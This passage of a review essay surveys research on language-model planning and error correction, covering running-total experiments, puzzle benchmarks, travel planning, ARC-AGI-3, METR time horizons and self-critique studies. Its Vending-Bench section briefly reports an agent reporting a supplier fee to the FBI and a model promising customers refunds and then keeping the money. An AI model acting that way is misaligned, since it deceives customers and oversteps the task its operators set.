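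Sinha and colleagues then found that real models' accuracy on each step, *p*, fell as a run went on. They gave open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families one word per turn and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning. Nearly all of the models got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

To find out why, they rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Very large models without reasoning, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were near perfect after a clean history but still got worse after a faulty one. Errors are therefore not independent here, which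 makes long tasks harder than the independence assumption implies.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem. Their accuracy stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewards success instead of a likely continuation of the text, and they note that these models did not refer to their old answers while reasoning. Deleting older turns also helped the models without reasoning, but telling models to recheck their totals did not reliably help.

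Finally, they measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Models that answered directly managed no more than six. With reasoning, the results were:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, and Gemini's to about one in 540. Addition is an easier test than the Tower of Hanoi because a model can add the numbers in any order, whereas each move in the puzzle depends on the one before. Still, models with such different error rates would collapse at very different sizes in Apple's puzzles even if they all used the same methods.

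Sinha and colleagues argue that the models Apple tested knew the plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before failing. This is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, but it doesn't work for River Crossing, where the models made their first error almost at once.

A sudden drop in accuracy doesn't need a sudden change in how a model works, either. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies in how a model picks out the relevant earlier tokens add up over a long task and cause a wrong answer once they pass a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of ways *q* in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, it reduces to

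accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)),

where *c* is the length of the task. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted a variety of tasks better than a constant error rate did, but it failed completely on one.

### A million moves without an error

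If slips cause the collapse, catching them should prevent it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used fairly small models without reasoning training to complete a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, with no mistakes. Each call to a model produced a single move, and a program repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. The program also discarded badly formatted answers, because formatting errors often accompany other errors.

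If a model is right with probability *p* and its errors all agree on one wrong move, the right move wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With 99% accuracy per call, a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of completing all the moves, and a lead of four about 99%. The calculation assumes that repeated calls err independently, so the team tried to filter out answers likely to share an error.

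The result shows that such models can carry out a million-move solution with outside software guiding them. It isn't evidence about planning, because the researchers had already divided the task into steps. Voting would be harder to apply to most real tasks, which don't come divided into steps with one right answer each.

### Counting squares in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple version of the box-pushing game Sokoban. Each map is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction. The corridors are 5 to 100 squares long and run in four orientations.

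Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT OSS 120B, and accuracy fell steadily once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. A model that answers "right" 41 times when the solution has 40 moves gets no credit, so the test mostly measures counting. They also see miscounting as the main cause of failure, though some answers moved the player through the box. In long corridors, the models often repeated the same action or piece of reasoning until they reached the 32,768-token limit.

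An experiment with a conventional planner supports the counting explanation. GPT-5-mini described each map in PDDL, and the planner then searched for the solution. This helped only modestly. Only seven of the 320 attempts had PDDL syntax errors. The usual failure was a valid description of a corridor of the wrong length, which led the planner to solve the wrong puzzle.

In the first version of the study, Monti and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the models had a "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". In the abstract of the journal version, they instead attributed the failures to an accumulation of errors that the model can't recover from, which fits their evidence much better. GPT-5 and other models have written valid plans of hundreds of steps for competition tasks, so 25 moves is not a general limit on planning.

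### The 8-puzzle with and without a list of legal moves

The 8-puzzle depends more on finding a plan. Eight numbered tiles and one gap fill a three-by-three grid, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. No starting position needs more than 31 moves, so solution length is a minor problem. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave 50 of these puzzles to GPT-5 with reasoning, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B.

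GPT-5 solved 8% of the puzzles when given only the rules, and 30% when the prompt also showed how to search by estimating each tile's distance from its place. No other model reached 10%, and Llama solved none. Most of the weaker models' failures were illegal moves. GPT-5 reached 68% when it was allowed up to three more attempts and told what each error was and how long the shortest solution was. Its successful runs took 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens on average.

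Schepanowski and Ling then tried to isolate planning by removing the need to work out which moves were legal. A program showed the model the board, the legal moves and its previous move, prompted it for one move, applied that move and repeated the process. No model solved any puzzle. Every GPT-5 attempt ended because the board returned to an earlier position, which the test counted as failure. GPT-5-mini usually reached the 50-move limit but got only about six moves closer to the goal.

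They conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to track the board. The result supports this, because a model that worked out a full solution at each turn and gave its first move would have reached the goal. But in this version, each call also started with no record of the plan behind the last move, so a model that switched routes between turns could undo its own progress. This probably explains part of GPT-5's fall from 30% to zero. A fairer test would supply the legal moves and also let the model keep a record of its plan.

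### Reasoning effort in newer models

All the models in these puzzle studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the closest evidence on newer ones comes from other tasks. Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro block problems and found that its use of reasoning tokens rose in proportion to plan length, even for solutions of hundreds of moves. Monti and colleagues also found that token use rose with corridor length, in both right and wrong answers. The shrinking effort that Apple reported is therefore not a general property of reasoning models, though Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also saw it in Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi.

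The amount of reasoning may be a poor guide to ability. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, used 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved only 32% of the tasks. The weaker models reasoned for almost as long on easy tasks as on hard ones, while the stronger models reasoned mainly on the hard tasks.

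## Agents at work: travel plans, games and long tasks

In the tests described so far, a model usually wrote its whole plan in one go, and the prompt stated every rule. Most real tasks require finding information along the way. Someone booking a holiday has to look up flight prices, and a programmer has to run the code to find out whether a fix works. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model picks an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick the next action.

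An agent therefore has to gather facts that a planning test would have supplied, and a careless action may use up money or make the goal unreachable. But it doesn't have to foresee everything. If mistakes are visible and easy to undo, an agent can make a lot of progress with little planning by trying things and fixing its mistakes.

### Travel plans

GPT-4 met every requirement on fewer than 1% of the trips in *TravelPlanner* (2024). The test has 1,225 requests, which vary in trip length and in how many demands the traveller makes, such as a budget or a type of room. The agent uses tools to look up flights, hotels and restaurants, then writes a day-by-day itinerary. A program checks whether the itinerary meets the traveller's demands and some common-sense conditions, such as not repeating a restaurant.

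An itinerary fails if it misses a single requirement, so a model can score low even when most of each itinerary is right. A score below 1% still means almost no itinerary was usable as written.

Some of those failures came from poor information gathering rather than poor planning. But *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview succeeded only 10% of the time even when it had all the information it needed. In the paper's own system, a language model turned each request into formal constraints, and a conventional solver then searched for a trip that satisfied them. This system succeeded on 93.9% of requests. Because the solver did the planning, the result is little evidence of whether the language model can plan, but it does show that software that searches properly could handle the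 requests.

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to gather information by putting the output of tools such as Google Flights and Google Calendar in the prompt. It sets three tasks: finding a meeting time that fits several calendars, scheduling visits to friends around a city, and ordering the cities on a trip so that each has a direct flight to the next. GPT-4 solved 31.1% of the trip problems and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8%. No model reached 5% on trips with ten cities, which can be ordered in 3.6 million ways.

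Newer models have caught up with this test on their own. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes software that coordinates several language-model agents and a conventional planner. It brought no improvement over plain GPT-5.4 or Gemini-3-flash, because both had already saturated Natural Plan. It did help the smaller GPT-5-mini:

| Task | GPT-5-mini alone | GPT-5-mini with the added software |
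|---|---|---|
| Calendar scheduling | 88% | 93.3% |
| Meeting planning | 24% | 53.3% |
| Trip planning | 2% | 8.0% |

The 2% score on trip planning is suspicious because GPT-4, two model generations earlier, scored 31.1%. Differences in prompts, problem samples or marking seem a more likely explanation than a real decline, so the improvement within each row is better evidence than the absolute scores.

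The travel tests of 2026 are harder, more because of travellers' demands than because of the routes. *Trip+* (2026) has 153 conversations with 570 user turns, in which the traveller's wishes change or new conditions force the agent to replan. Agents often produced feasible itineraries but lost track of the traveller's earlier requests or planned days that didn't suit that traveller. A language model playing the traveller scores factors such as fatigue and budget stress, which is more subjective than checking constraints.

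### Games with no instructions

Unlike travel requests, the 135 small games in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) come with no stated goal and no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action, including clicking on a cell and undoing a move. The player has to find out what each action does and guess what counts as winning before planning how to win. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and uses half of those to test commercial models.

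Models score higher when they use fewer actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the level scores (*h*/*a*)², with a cap for models that beat the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%. Later levels count for more, so an agent that matches the human baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

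At launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had solved more of the competition planning tasks than the best classical planner, scored 0.4%. Those planning tasks come with every rule stated, so the contrast looked like strong evidence that models could plan in a world described to them but couldn't work out an unfamiliar one.

The foundation states that people can solve 100% of the games, but it accepted a game if at least two of ten testers finished it, so a typical person would not finish them all. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which makes the gap between people and models smaller than the 100% figure suggests.

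ARC Prize then examined 160 replays of two slightly newer models, which also scored below 1%. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the most common failure was noticing what an action did but never building a usable rule from it. In one game, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth step that one key turned a container and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target pattern. Models also mistook games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes a model won the first level by luck and carried its wrong theory into the second.

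### What the two set-ups measure

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI traced part of the trouble to the official test software. The software deleted a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see recent moves and its own brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of dropping it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

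OpenAI obviously had an interest in a higher score. But François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted the point. The Decoder quotes him as calling general-purpose settings fair if their makers did not develop them for this test and every customer can use them. ARC Prize now reports both set-ups, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each level of reasoning effort:

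| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model kept its memory, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort. Effort made a large difference only in the standard set-up, where the model has to rebuild its understanding from notes. There, it did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply instead, and the standard software carries forward the reply but not the private reasoning.

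Between moves in the standard set-up, a model loses any plan it hasn't written down, so its score reflects note-taking as well as planning. The same problem arose in the study of GPT-5 on the 8-puzzle when the model had to give one move at a time. ARC Prize defends the standard set-up because it is identical for every company's models and because, in its view, a truly general system should cope with it. Both are reasonable grounds for keeping it, but the adapted set-up seems fairer for the narrower question of whether a model can discover rules and plan with them, since the human testers remembered their thoughts between moves.

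By November 2026, ARC Prize's results page listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The page gives one score per release and doesn't specify the set-up. Its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches that model's score on the adapted set-up, so the other high scores probably come from adapted set-ups too. These scores don't show how the newest models would do on the standard set-up.

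Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to write software designed around three public games, then tested it on the others. With one version, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. A good deal of such a high score comes from the programmers' insight. In a separate experiment, GPT-6 Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and search programs for each game. That is impressive, but the programs did much of the searching.

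Even on the standard set-up, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September. Some of this gain could come from practice on similar games. The foundation believes that developers had, deliberately or not, trained on many tasks resembling those in its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used those benchmarks' colour code correctly without having been told it. The private games use different mechanics from the public ones, which limits the benefit of such practice without ruling it out. Blind trial and error can't explain the scores, because in the adapted set-up GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

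### Keeping a business going

The ARC games are short, and their rules never change. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could keep pursuing a goal over a much longer run. The agent starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. These decisions are easy individually but hard to make consistently over a run that can exceed 20 million tokens.

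Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for a single human player, but its worst run ended below the starting balance. Most models had runs that failed, typically after the agent misread a delivery date or forgot an order. In one, Claude decided that the business had closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The failures didn't coincide with the model's memory filling up, so Backlund and Petersson doubted that memory limits caused them. Instead, the agents seem to have been unable to return to a sensible plan after a small mistake. Earlier errors similarly led to new ones in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues.

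Their company, Andon Labs, later released a harder version. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished its simulated year with about $8,000 on average. The company estimated that a good player could make roughly $63,000. Profit is also an incomplete measure of a good plan. Andon Labs reported that the model promised customers refunds and then kept the money.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents mainly on software tasks and rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent makes six attempts at each task. METR then fits a curve in which the chance of success *p* falls as the human time *t* grows:

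*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here β controls how steeply the chance of success falls, and *h* is the task length at which that chance is one half, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at *h* × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of *h* if β is 1.

The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is usually much shorter than a person's. It also hides a lot of variation among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

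By early 2026, METR's task suite had too few long tasks to tell the strongest models apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. In November 2026 it published an extended suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

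The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. A tenfold increase in horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

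These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't plan at all. METR excludes tasks that split easily into independent pieces, and its typical long task is debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem. An agent that finishes a week of such work must be putting dependent steps into a workable order. But the horizon doesn't measure how much of the success comes from planning. Agents also benefit from knowing how to program and from being able to run the code, read the error message and try again. Retrying is unusually easy in software because a failed test wastes only a few seconds, whereas a surgeon or a bridge builder can't work by trial and error.

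Results also get worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. The extended suite includes tasks that call for judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times too long. Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, but METR also warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

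An agent's success on such work depends on both deciding what to do next and carrying it out. A test could separate the two by having each model design experiments and draw the conclusions while the same coding agent runs the experiments, so that differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison.

### Acting without looking

An agent can finish a task even if some of its steps weren't allowed. In their October 2026 study, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used a plan validator to check each action. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They deliberately left out reasoning models because they wanted to test prompting methods that other researchers had invented for models without reasoning training. The study therefore describes an earlier generation of agents, despite its date.

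GPT-4o did best, but its success rate fell from 78% when it wrote a complete plan in advance to 40% when it acted step by step. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and they never checked it in 58% of the attempts in which they took any action. The lack of checking can't be the whole explanation, since a model that writes its plan in advance doesn't check either. The researchers suspect that agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. Adding a second copy of the model to review each action left the share of attempts that ended in a forbidden action almost unchanged and caused many more to run out of time.

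Whether they wrote complete plans or worked step by step, the models recognised impossible goals in only 32 of 360 attempts. One such goal was a delivery to a city whose only truck the researchers had removed. More than half of the successes with complete plans came from a single task, in which a robot had no working gripper. Most of the step-by-step failures ended in a forbidden action, which stopped the attempt at once, so some agents may not have got far enough to notice that the goal was impossible.

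Travel researchers, too, have begun to include impossible tasks. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) has a category of requests that the agent should recognise as beyond its abilities. Repeating the formal study with current models would be cheap. At the researchers' average costs, all 1,800 attempts came to about $27, and most laboratories could afford even a reasoning model that cost a hundred times as much per attempt.

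## Experiments on finding errors in an answer or an argument

An agent can recover from a mistake if a tool reports it, as when a program fails to run. Otherwise, the model has to notice the mistake itself. A reviewer has to decide whether an answer contains an error, locate the error, and repair it. The first experiments mostly combined these tasks by having a model review its own answers and comparing its scores before and after. Later experiments tested them separately and found that models were much better at some than at others.

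### Why a second look lowered scores

Reviewing can repair wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. If a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly, repairs a share *r* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *h* of its right ones, reviewing raises the score only if

(1 − *a*) × *r* > *a* × *h*.

If a model gets half its answers right, reviewing them raises its score as long as it corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. A model that is right 95% of the time has to correct wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate it spoils right ones, because it has so few wrong answers to correct. A lower score after review therefore doesn't prove that a model is bad at spotting errors.

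*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used three prompts. The first asked for an answer, the second for a review of that answer, and the third repeated the question with the review attached. The model could go through two rounds of review. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts). For the results in the last column of the table, the software compared the model's answers with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as they matched.

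| Test and model | First answer (%) | After two reviews (%) | With reviews that stop at the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| CommonSenseQA, GPT-4 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Earlier studies had reported gains like those in the last column. Stopping at the right answer makes *h* zero, so the score can't fall, and the model gets extra guesses whenever it is wrong. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so two more random guesses among the options GPT-3.5 hadn't tried would have corrected half of its wrong answers and raised its score to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing. GPT-4 would have reached 91% by guessing, more than it reached by reviewing.

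Huang and colleagues found other reasons to doubt the earlier gains. In one study of a writing task, the review prompt contained useful instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang's group added those instructions to the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without review and 75.1% after it. In another study, copies of a model debated their answers. On GSM8K, a debate with nine responses scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

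The evidence that review lowers accuracy is less consistent than the evidence that it doesn't help. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 90% after review, a loss of three questions out of 200, and with a different review prompt it lost only one. GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonSenseQA probably has more to do with the prompt, since asking a model to review its answer can push it towards another plausible option.

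### Locating an error and repairing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the ability to find errors separately from the ability to correct them. They collected 2,186 worked answers by the model PaLM 2 to five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that people swap. In one answer, the model sorts four words and drops one at the fourth step. For four of the tasks, people without special expertise marked the first error in each answer and agreed almost perfectly about where it was.

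GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. Its accuracy varied widely by task. When it reasoned about each step in turn, it scored 90.7% on tracking swapped objects but only 10.3% on logical deduction. Checking every step can also lead a model to reject more correct answers, because each check may raise a false alarm. A checker that wrongly rejects one sound step in ten would reject 57% of flawless eight-step answers.

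The researchers gave PaLM 2 the location of the first error and had it rewrite the answer from that step onward. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made at most 11% of the right ones wrong. Rewriting from a randomly chosen step corrected only 5% to 22%, so knowing the location helped. Most wrong answers stayed wrong, however, so "can correct them" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the result. The method was crude, because the model simply generated alternatives to the faulty step until one differed from the original. A model that can identify why a step is wrong might do better.

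Even knowing exactly where an error is won't always raise a score. On the task with swapped objects, the method corrected 43.9% of wrong answers but made 6.7% of right answers wrong. By the inequality above, it would lower the score of any model that was already right more than about 87% of the time. That threshold is approximate because the researchers had just 45 right answers for this task.

### GPT-4 as a checker of plans and colourings

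Kambhampati's group had argued that language models should be no better at checking plans than at making them. They tested this on GPT-4 with problems where a program can check whether a solution is right. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) gave the model 100 block problems. GPT-4 solved 40 in a single attempt. It solved 55 when it checked its own plans and tried again for up to 15 rounds, and 88 when the plan validator VAL checked them.

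In the study, GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid. This share greatly overstates how often GPT-4 approves a bad plan. The process ended as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, while an invalid plan that it rejected usually led to another attempt and was left out of the count.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) measured the error rates on a separate set of solutions. They added the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, in which linked points must have different colours. All figures in the table are percentages.

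| Task | Solved in one attempt | Solved when GPT-4 checks | Solved when a program names the first error | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 97.1 |

GPT-4 rejected nearly all the graph colourings and Mystery Blocksworld plans it was asked to check. Its verdicts on colourings were right 72.4% of the time, but rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time. Its verdicts on ordinary Blocksworld problems were informative, though the exact rates are uncertain because the paper reports an overall accuracy of 71.8% while its error counts imply 82.4%.

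*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reported that GPT-4 discarded correct graph colourings when it checked its own answers. GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of 100 problems but failed to recognise any of them, usually because it wrongly claimed that two points of the same colour were linked. Its score fell from 16% without self-checking to 1% with it.

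Only colouring clearly shows the "significant performance collapse" that the 2024 paper reports with self-critique. Self-checking improved the Blocksworld score, and scores on the other two tasks changed by two and four problems out of 100. Stechly and colleagues also concluded that the content of the feedback matters little, since a program that picks out a correct solution from many independent attempts does about as well. This holds for colouring, but in Blocksworld 15 independent attempts solved 68% of problems and 25 solved 72%, compared with 87% when VAL identified the first error. So a good part of the benefit GPT-4 got from VAL in the group's earlier experiments probably came from the feedback and not just the extra attempts.

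### Telling the model how to check

According to the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, self-correction works with reliable outside feedback, such as VAL's, or after large-scale fine-tuning. A later retest suggests that good instructions can also be enough when the rules for a valid answer are explicit.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, repeated the planning experiment with models from 2024 that had no reasoning training. The model wrote a plan, checked it and tried again, up to ten times, with its earlier plans and criticisms in the prompt. On PlanBench's 600 ordinary block problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. It reached 89.3% when the model checked each plan five times and took a majority vote. With the validator VAL as the checker, it reached 91.5%, so the model's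 own checking was nearly as useful.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. The smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on block problems. On Mystery Blocksworld, Gemini improved from 22.3% to 37.8%. Using VAL gave no better result (37.3%), so the remaining difficulty there was in producing a valid plan rather than recognising one.

The wording of the checking prompt accounted for most of the difference. The full prompt gave the rules of the domain and told the model to look up each action's preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state. The researchers then tested versions with parts removed, using 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. Gemini's first plans were right about 56% of the time in every version.

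| Checking prompt | Score after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Domain rules and three instructions per action | 79.5% |
| Three instructions per action, no rules | 74.4% |
| "Verify each action", without the three instructions | 64.0% |
| A general request to verify the plan by reasoning | 57.5% |

With the general request, the process used about 3.4 model calls per problem. One plan and one check take two calls, so Gemini must have approved most plans almost immediately, whether or not they were correct. GPT-4's poor results in 2023 came from prompts that did not specify how to check, so it may have done poorly partly because it did not check each step, rather than because it couldn't.

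The researchers supplied the checking method, so the model only had to follow it, but the method is just the definition of a valid plan. A model that can apply that definition to a new plan is doing more than retrieving criticisms from its training data, which is all that Kambhampati's group had expected of it. The model's most common error was still approving bad plans. The result is also less relevant to tasks without explicit rules, such as judging an essay.

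Reasoning models seem to do much of this checking before they answer. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared self-correction methods on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. The methods could raise accuracy, especially on complex problems, but they added little for reasoning models and took a lot of time. Reinforcement learning may have already taught those models to look for mistakes in their chain of thought, leaving fewer for a separate review to find.

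### Errors in a model's own text

A model that misses an error may be unable to recognise it, or may simply not look. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer appeared at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. The measure, which Tsui calls the blind spot, is

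1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text).

A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own would have a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model of 2025, still had a blind spot of 41.4%.

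Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but usually didn't start to. Tsui attributes this to their training examples. In five common datasets for instruction tuning, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that mark a change of mind. In two datasets that reasoning models generated, the medians are 30 and 170. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced its blind spot by 76%, which is good evidence that the training data is at least part of the cause.

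Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears. A user's message is followed by a new reply, which is a natural place to object, whereas an error in the model's own text comes in the middle of a reply or at the end of a complete one.

A bigger limitation is that planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they missed most real errors whether the text was their own or attributed to the user. A prompt like "Wait" can help a model use knowledge it already has, but many mistakes probably go uncorrected because the model lacks the knowledge to fix them.

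### Marking the first wrong step

ProcessBench is a widely used test of whether a model can locate an error in somebody else's working. *NCV* (2025) describes it as a set of 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, from primary school to Olympiad level. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. The score combines accuracy on flawed solutions, *x*, with accuracy on flawless ones, *y*, as 2*xy*/(*x* + *y*). A checker that rejects everything therefore scores zero, whereas a simple count of correct verdicts would give it credit for every flawed solution. Such a count would have overstated GPT-4's performance on graph colouring. A checker that passes 90% of flawless solutions and locates 40% of the errors scores 55%.

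Many of the systems tested on ProcessBench are process reward models, which are trained specifically to grade each step of a solution. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ProcessBench showed several of them generalised poorly to harder problems. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the best grader was trained on a large number of labelled steps, while one trained on automatically estimated labels did very badly. Direct practice at locating errors thus still seems to matter for these models, but the finding may not apply to large reasoning models, which learn from different data.

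### Rejecting a solution without finding its flaw

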